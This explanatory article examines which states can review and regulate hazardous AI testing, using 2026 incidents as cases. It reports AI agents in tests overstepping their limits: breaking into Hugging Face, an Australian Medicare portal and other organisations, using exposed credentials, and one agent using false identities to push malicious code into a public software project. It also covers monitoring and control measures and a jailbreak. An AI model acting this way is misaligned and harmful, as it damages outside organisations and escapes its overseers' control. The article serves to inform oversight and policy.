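# Jurisdictional oversight of hazardous AI testing and deployment

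## Hazardous AI tests and the authorities that can review them

Jurisdictional oversight of artificial intelligence concerns which state may review an AI system, and what action that state can take, when work on the system crosses borders. A company can train a model in one country, test it on rented computers in a second and cause damage in a third, and the three governments may have different rules for what the company did, or none. This problem arose in several tests in 2026, when AI agents (models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser) entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

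### What makes a test hazardous

A hazardous AI test is one that could injure people or damage systems outside the test, because the tester has switched off safeguards, the AI can act on the real world, or the test subjects are people. Most AI tests endanger nobody, such as when a developer gives a model thousands of exam questions and counts the correct answers.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, undergo dangerous-capability tests, which measure the worst a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping a novice make a pathogen. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It left them with internet access and disabled the filters developers normally use to block such behaviour. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent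 went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to do this. US security and standards agencies have since coined the term "control incident" for such events. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. The definition excludes actions that an outsider induced by planting instructions for the agent to find.

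Testing driverless cars is hazardous in a more familiar way, since it endangers other people on the road who never agreed to take part. In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator at the wheel. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was in control.

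In a medical trial, the people at risk are the subjects. Suppose a hospital lets a new program choose insulin doses for half of its diabetic patients while doctors choose for the rest. The trial is meant to find out how often the program errs, so patients suffer any errors before anyone knows the rate. They can at least hear the risks and refuse, which neither Elaine Herzberg nor the software maintainer whom AISI's test agent tried to deceive had the chance to do. That is a good part of the case for having someone other than the tester review a test beforehand.

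### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. They collect and clean data, then pre-train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses. They combine the result with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a working system, which they then deploy, monitor and update. Testing happens at more than one stage. Developers typically alternate between refining and testing until the results satisfy them, and an outside body may get pre-release access, which lets it test the model before the public can use it.

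Deployment means putting a system to work on real tasks, and it often begins inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this internal use from development because the system is already performing tasks and generating value, though only for its developer. Release to customers or the public may come later or not at all. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, announced the model on 7 April, and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

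Testing an AI model can be more dangerous than releasing the finished product, partly because evaluators have to remove a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. AISI tested with the filters off for this reason. Developers also "frequently" give the US government's testing body models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may also read a company's private code, run programs on its servers and launch new training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. The model under test is usually more capable than anything on sale, and fewer outsiders are watching it.

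A fair reply is that tests are small. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, whereas a released product may have millions of users. AISI also blames its own set-up for some of what happened. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules of the exercise, although in other runs the agent overstepped even when it had the instructions it needed. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside a test. The evidence therefore supports a claim about individual runs, about one in twelve of which went out of bounds under conditions that no paying customer gets. It does not show that tests do more damage in total than products do.

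### Which state may make the rules

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for two kinds of authority. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for conduct, which often extends well beyond its border. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel obedience by searching a building, seizing a server or arresting someone, and this power mostly ends at the border.

Three grounds for a state's authority to make rules matter most for AI. Territory is the oldest. A state may regulate whatever happens within its borders, whoever does it. Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Under the effects doctrine, a state may also regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. The effects doctrine has caused the most disputes. In 1945, in a case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, a US appeals court held that American competition law could reach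 agreements made abroad if they were meant to affect American trade and did so. Other governments objected for decades, and in 1980 Britain passed a law that lets ministers forbid businesses in the UK to comply with certain foreign trade measures.

Harm done through computers may cause fewer disputes over jurisdiction, because the state where a hacked machine is located can argue that part of the offence took place on its territory. But hacking laws commonly depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an AI system breaks in without a person's instruction.

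The *Lotus* case shows how the two kinds of authority work together. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, found that Turkey had not broken international law by trying the officer for a collision whose effects fell on a Turkish ship. It also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless treaty or custom permits it. Turkey could act because the officer had come into port. If the *Lotus* had sailed straight home, Turkish law would still have applied to the collision, but Turkey would not have had the officer in custody.

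### Three reviewing bodies

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK government, and the government's website now lists it under the Cabinet Office. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it tests frontier models for skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, for autonomous behaviour, and for how well their safeguards hold. When AISI was a few months old, the British technology trade association techUK (2024) stressed that AISI was not a regulator and that developers would still decide whether to release their systems.

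In the US, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates AI models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and gave it its present name in 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. In May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements, NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the center had no permanent basis in statute at the time.

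The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties that the EU AI Act places on companies providing general-purpose AI models. The duties are heavier for the top tier, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A companion Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it must tell the Office, among other things, how they have used a model, including to build or check other models, and what security measures protect it. Developers who do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

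### How strong a review is

Review strength is how much an authority can require, see and stop, in law and in practice. It depends on which stages the rules cover, whether compliance is mandatory, what the reviewer may see, whether the reviewer can stop the activity, and whether it has the means to do so.

Many AI rules have gaps in coverage because legislators borrowed the pattern of product law, in which duties begin when goods reach the market. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, would be enforceable only against systems that a company releases. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does address internal use. It calls for developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define that word.

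Whether a duty is legally binding matters most when relations deteriorate. Britain has no dedicated AI statute and relies on agreements, IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported in August 2026. The next month AISI disclosed Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, amid reports that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. By October the British AI minister had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation again, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In the meantime, AISI had no legal order to rely on. Binding duties can also be weak. Delaney and colleagues observe that SB 53 requires a developer to describe its precautions and follow its own plan, but sets no minimum standard for the plan.

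Reviewers' access to information varies widely between industries. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Under SB 53, California receives summaries of risk but not the underlying test data. No authority can independently determine which models a company is running internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) attributes this problem partly to rules that address internal use without specifying what information developers must provide.

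Even fewer authorities can stop a test. The FDA can put a drug trial on hold. AISI could halt its own hacking exercise in July 2026, but it has no authority to halt a similar one inside a company. Authorities also need staff, money, computers and someone in charge. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compared CAISI in November 2026 with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls itself, publishes the data and uses them to set national standards. At that time, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

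An authority's access to models does not make up for a lack of legal power, or the reverse. AISI has extensive access, including to unreleased models with their filters off, but it cannot compel developers to do anything. California has that power but mostly receives documents. Either arrangement can be defended. Developers may be more candid with a tester who cannot punish them, and a tester with access to working models learns things that no filing would contain. But the company can end that access, and it might do so just when the results become awkward.

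### One test, three countries

In a hypothetical case, a company with its headquarters and engineers in country A rents servers in country B. It uses them to test an unreleased model on hacking tasks, with the filters off and internet access on. An agent in the test breaks into the booking system of a hospital in country C, and the hospital cancels operations for two days.

All three states have a ground for making rules. A can rely on the company's nationality, and on territory too, because the engineers gave their commands from there. B can rely on territory, since the computers ran there. C can point to the effects, and to the hospital's machines on its own soil. A is the home state and C the affected state. Suppose that their laws look like this:

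| | A: seat of the company | B: site of the servers | C: place of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Release only | None; B has no AI law | Testing, internal use and release |
| Does a duty bind? | Yes, from release onwards | No | Yes, wherever the test runs |
| What can the reviewer see? | A safety report just before release | Nothing without a warrant | Whatever the company sends |
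| Can it stop the test? | Not under its AI law | Yes, by seizing the servers in a criminal case | No |
| Does it have the means? | Yes, a large expert agency | No AI specialists | Yes, a large expert agency |

C has the strictest law of the three and learns of the test from the hospital. Its agency can open a case and impose a fine, but its officers cannot enter the company's offices in A or the data centre in B. They must ask those governments for help, and A may answer that the company broke none of its laws. The police in B could have stopped the test at any moment but had no reason to look. A was best placed to act because it can both make rules for the company's directors and enforce them, including through a court order to stop the test and hand over the logs. But A's legislature chose to start the duty at release, so the experts at A's agency had nothing to examine.

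C has more leverage if the company has assets or sales there. C can seize the company's local bank account or office to collect the fine. If the company sells its products in C, C can also make their sale conditional on receiving the records of its tests, including tests run in B.

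## AI tests that did harm in other countries in 2026

Several real tests in the summer of 2026 went much like that hypothetical one. AI agents left their test environments, or acted beyond the limits of the test, and broke into or attacked the systems of outside organisations. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran most of these tests, and the British government's AISI ran one. As far as the public record shows, no regulator discovered any of the intrusions. Usually the tester or the victim found them, and what a government could do next depended on when and how much the tester told it.

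### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers store and share models and code. On 16 July 2026 it reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose. Its co-founder Clément Delangue later wrote in a post that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (quoted in Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*).

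On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had breached Hugging Face's system. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI had been measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, with safeguards lowered for the test. The models targeted Hugging Face's database because it held secret information they could use in the evaluation.

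Jurisdiction was simpler in this case than in any other that year. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, but its headquarters are in New York. American authorities could therefore question staff and seize records at both companies without asking another government. The FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Its refusal neither confirms nor rules out an investigation.

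The detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and METR, a private research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on 26 August and linked to METR's investigation. METR has no legal powers, so it depends on what a company agrees to show it.

OpenAI's technical report included details that could only have come from the company's own records. The agents had used exposed login credentials belonging to other organisations, which OpenAI then identified. In May, agents had used an internal software tool to communicate with one another in ways that OpenAI did not expect, and in early July they compromised the same tool and caused an outage. Both episodes took place on OpenAI's own systems. If the law had required companies to report near-misses, an authority might have had two warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face,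 provided that OpenAI's staff understood at the time what was happening.

### A government body as the tester

AISI's hacking exercise differs from the other cases because the tester was part of a government. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in tests of seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The numbers are small, and one Mythos 5 agent's sustained activity produced most of the actions. Still, a body that can test several companies' models with the filters off can make comparisons that are hard for any one developer.

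AISI learned what was happening on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It admits that this was general monitoring and that it had nothing monitoring the evaluation as it ran. It also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment soon enough.

The agent's main target was a software project on GitHub, an American platform with users worldwide. Because the agent used false identities, neither the maintainer who refused its code nor a member of the public who opened the code in an isolated environment had any obvious way to tell that a British government body was running the agent. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached.

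GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service, so a private company's platform rules prohibited some of what a law might have prohibited. No other British agency had powers under an AI law to inspect the exercise. AISI said it would bring in METR for an independent review, but the two were still settling its scope when AISI published. A later section on state responsibility covers whether Britain owed anything to the countries whose residents its agents targeted.

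### Three unnamed organisations and a German wiki

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic also reviewed about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* described the three as unidentified. It also reported that Google's consumer model, Gemini, had broken into several systems by guessing login credentials.

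A developer has a decent reason to keep its victims' names out of the news, since publishing them could show other attackers where to look. But a government cannot investigate an intrusion on its territory if neither the developer nor the victim reports it. A confidential notice to the affected state would let it investigate without making the names public.

Another case, which OpenAI called the "wiki incident", involved the German site DseWiki. OpenAI did not discuss it publicly until Reuters had reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, a republished Reuters report, noted that OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited. In its statement, the company conceded that it had to expand its disclosure practices and added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (unintended behaviour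 by a model) found in training, evaluation or use. Germany could claim jurisdiction because the site is German, but what the European Commission can demand depends on how far the EU AI Act applies to tests run elsewhere.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented because in November 2026 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) contains a timeline based on these messages.

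In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions that published statistics should have answered. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model had trouble finding the figure, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, and OpenAI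 found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

News outlets gave different dates for the breach. KSL's *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*, an Associated Press story from 24 September, put it on 18 July. By November the agency was giving the month as June, as in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gave 18 June from the start. The timeline from the tabled documents confirms June. The agent broke in at around four or five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, where OpenAI is based. The events listed below under 12 August and 10 September likewise happened on 11 August and 9 September, California time.

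| Date (eastern Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
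| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute have all heard | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which it found while checking billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. That delay is partly excusable because there was so much to search. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, since the company by then knew what its model had done and to whom. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

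The government then added a two-week delay of its own. OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for such reports, so Services Australia's staff spent several days checking whether the weakness was real, although the email described a break-in that had already happened. TRT Haber's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi* reported that the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority for such attacks, did not learn of the break-in until 15 September.

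OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. According to the email, a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which OpenAI published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to the text reproduced by IT-Online. The statement also covered three other public bodies, with which Marles had described the agents' dealings as "entirely normal". OpenAI reported that agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the Victorian Department of Health, they had used an exposed access key, and OpenAI could not say how much of the information they retrieved was meant to be accessible.

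The list of sites was still growing in October, when Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) referred to a sixth. Australian investigators could examine their own server, but they needed OpenAI's records in the US to learn what the agents had been asked to do and where else they had gone.

### Why nobody faced charges

Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face charges. By 10 November the answer for this incident was no. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article said the agent had accessed Medicare data "without breaking any current law".

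These two explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the police never investigated, they never established whether anyone had broken the law. The obvious party to report a crime was Services Australia, part of the same government that had called the breach unacceptable. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

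A prosecution would have been difficult in any case. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the basic hacking offence requires that a person intended to access restricted data and knew that the access was unauthorised. An AI model is not a person in law, and the staff who set the task wanted public statistics. The Code lets prosecutors attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the conduct. It is doubtful whether software, including an AI agent, counts as any of these.

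Several Australian AI experts nevertheless wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, argued that a company would face legal consequences if its employee committed a crime, and that AI companies should face them too. The comparison is fair when deciding who should bear the cost of the harm. It works less well for guilt, because a court can ask what an employee knew and intended, and the hacking offence depends on the answer. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to remove lack of knowledge as a defence, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

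### The review and the planned Australian law

The government responded with a "rapid review", which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was part of the incident. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it kept the findings secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

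Because the inquiry's report is unpublished, the public cannot read why Australian agencies failed to notice the breach, which the inquiry was supposed to examine. Australia's defences against cyberattack did not detect the intruder in 83 days, and the government learned of the breach from the intruder's owner. Marles said the report showed that those defences were already strong, which may still be true, since the portal was an old system with no sensitive data in it.

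The recommendations are cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the wording of the main ones:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, within a time limit, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause.
- Recommendation 4 asks for ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near-misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them. The model is Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company hands over about a cyber incident.
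- Recommendation 8 asks officials to look at reforming the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Another is a new "failure to prevent" offence.

The proposals do not yet bind developers. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that they set no reporting rule or start date. However, the government said it would do more than "consider" the proposals. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly of incidents. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Australian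 Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to do this work.

The "failure to prevent" offence is the most interesting proposal because prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone meant to break in. Under this due diligence standard, a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence built this way for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

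The outcome would then depend on what counts as reasonable, which could be hard to judge in a case like the June breach. A prosecutor could point out that the model ran without full safeguards and that OpenAI took weeks to notice. OpenAI has also said that its present monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff, which suggests that better precautions were feasible. The defence could cite the British government's AISI, which wrote in explaining its own exercise that open internet access and disabled filters "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". A court might accept that defence for a test in June 2026, but it would be much weaker for a test run after July, when the whole industry had seen the results. Albanese did not say directly whether the proposed laws would have covered the Medicare incident.

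Punishing companies for what they report could also discourage reporting. A developer that discloses quickly gives prosecutors evidence against it, and OpenAI's own search uncovered the Medicare breach. If disclosure leads to a criminal charge, a company's lawyers may advise it not to search thoroughly. HeadTopics reported that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, though the government has not yet set a deadline. The AI researcher Toby Walsh is more worried that penalties will be too weak. He wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

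An Australian statute could claim to cover a test in California on the ordinary ground that the damaged computers are in Australia. Enforcing it would be harder, but Australia has more leverage than many affected states would, because OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney and wants Australia to host more. That may also help to explain why OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary committee on 6 October.

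### The cases side by side

| Case | Tester and home state | Where the target was | Time to notification | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, US | Australia | 83 days after the breach, 29 after OpenAI had recorded it | Federal taskforce and rapid review; parliamentary committee; no police investigation |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, US | US | The victim found it; OpenAI identified its models 5 days after the victim's public report | METR investigated; the FBI declined to comment |
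| AISI exercise, 25–28 July | AISI, UK | GitHub (US) and its users | AISI noticed by 28 July and told GitHub before publishing | AISI and GitHub |
| Three organisations | Anthropic, US | Not identified | Not known | None known |
| DseWiki | OpenAI, US | Germany | Public acknowledgement only after a Reuters story | OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide |

OpenAI made the two slowest notifications on record, and has since promised more than any other company. At the hearing in Sydney, Kwon said that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened. There is some evidence that it meant this. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reported that the company had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours the week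 before. Kwon also backed a mandatory disclosure framework, and explained the earlier failure by saying that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a company doesn't need a standard to know that a government would want to hear about a break-in within a month.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. That is reassuring if the search was good, but Anthropic was checking its own records. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, now treats model testing itself as a source of danger, according to its annual report, quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

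OpenAI has promised Australia technical help and a task force with independent experts, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It has also blocked live internet access in the affected research environments, so models there can use only stored copies of web pages. Its most drastic measure was to pause training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, which leaves the decision to the company.

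## How strictly the main jurisdictions review frontier AI

OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume its paused tests because no American law requires a developer to get permission before testing a model. British law doesn't require it either, and Chinese law requires it for a few kinds of research at most. The three countries differ much more over release. Chinese law requires providers of public AI services to get clearance, the United States has come close to requiring clearance without a law, and Britain relies on developers to volunteer.

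### The voluntary federal framework

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose duties on private companies. The order gave several departments 60 days to produce a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for the models that score highest. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.

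The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, although the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, could still examine it under its own agreements with developers. Lawfare, an American legal publication, pointed out in June that the order gave the leading role to the security establishment rather than the civilian office that had previously run the government's evaluations. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the examination, but officials cancelled its signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders.

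By late June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to some form of government review, and the administration was pressing Meta, the last holdout among the large American developers, to join them. *The Once And Future Fable #4*, a newsletter post by thezvi, relayed this from the New York Times.

The agencies finished the framework at the end of July and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the framework, a seven-page document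 dated 31 July. The group had also asked for the records that identify the framework's legal authority.

Keeping a hacking benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. Those risks hardly apply to seven pages on how a company submits a model. While those pages remain secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike.

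### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing an order that promised voluntary review, the US administration imposed a mandatory restriction. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

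The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs an export licence for a particular product. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained the mechanism in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. American export law can treat giving a controlled item to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

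The government published no reasons for the order. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and the Atlantic Council linked the order to reports that Amazon researchers had found one. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic in an open letter. They may well have been right about what Anthropic had seen, but the company had received only verbal evidence, and outsiders cannot rule out that the government knew more.

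On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls a few days later, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 did not return to general use. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that only approved American institutions had access to it, and that nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies normally publish their rules.

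Pre-release access had not prevented any of this. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AISI and several private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The Commerce Department, which sent the letter, also had a testing agreement with the company, but the agreement evidently had no procedure for handling disagreements between the two over how to interpret the same results.

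The order also barred a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office from using Mythos 5, while her American colleague could still use it, even to help build its successor. During the ban, thezvi quoted a report that a more capable version of Mythos had already finished training. The most forceful step any American authority took against a frontier model in 2026 therefore cut off customers but did little to restrict the developer.

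### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center in August, he argues that the system developed cumulatively as the administration set a standard for covered models, forced Anthropic's models off the market, and then found that the next company complied without an order. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

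In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) returned to the subject and raised practical questions that secrecy creates, such as which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The government says review remains voluntary. The June order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI. The Atlantic Council noted that a senior official, speaking anonymously to Politico, described the letter to Anthropic as a last resort after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. On that account, the government's action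 on 12 June was an emergency measure, not a condition of doing business.

The administration has since pointed further towards self-regulation. On 29 September the president and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* described its four layers of control:

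- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promise to stop unintended hacking is the closest thing to a federal rule for the kind of test that went wrong in the summer, but a company that broke it would face damage to its reputation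 at most.

Conner's case is stronger on the power to stop a release than on any duty to ask permission. American law does not forbid a developer from publishing a covered model without showing it to anyone first. No developer is known to have tried this since June, so the penalty is uncertain. Export controls also restrict only foreigners' access, and a company that could verify nationality might have kept serving its American customers on 12 June. But few companies would give up their foreign customers to test this, and OpenAI's conduct two weeks later suggests that it took the events of 12 June as a warning.

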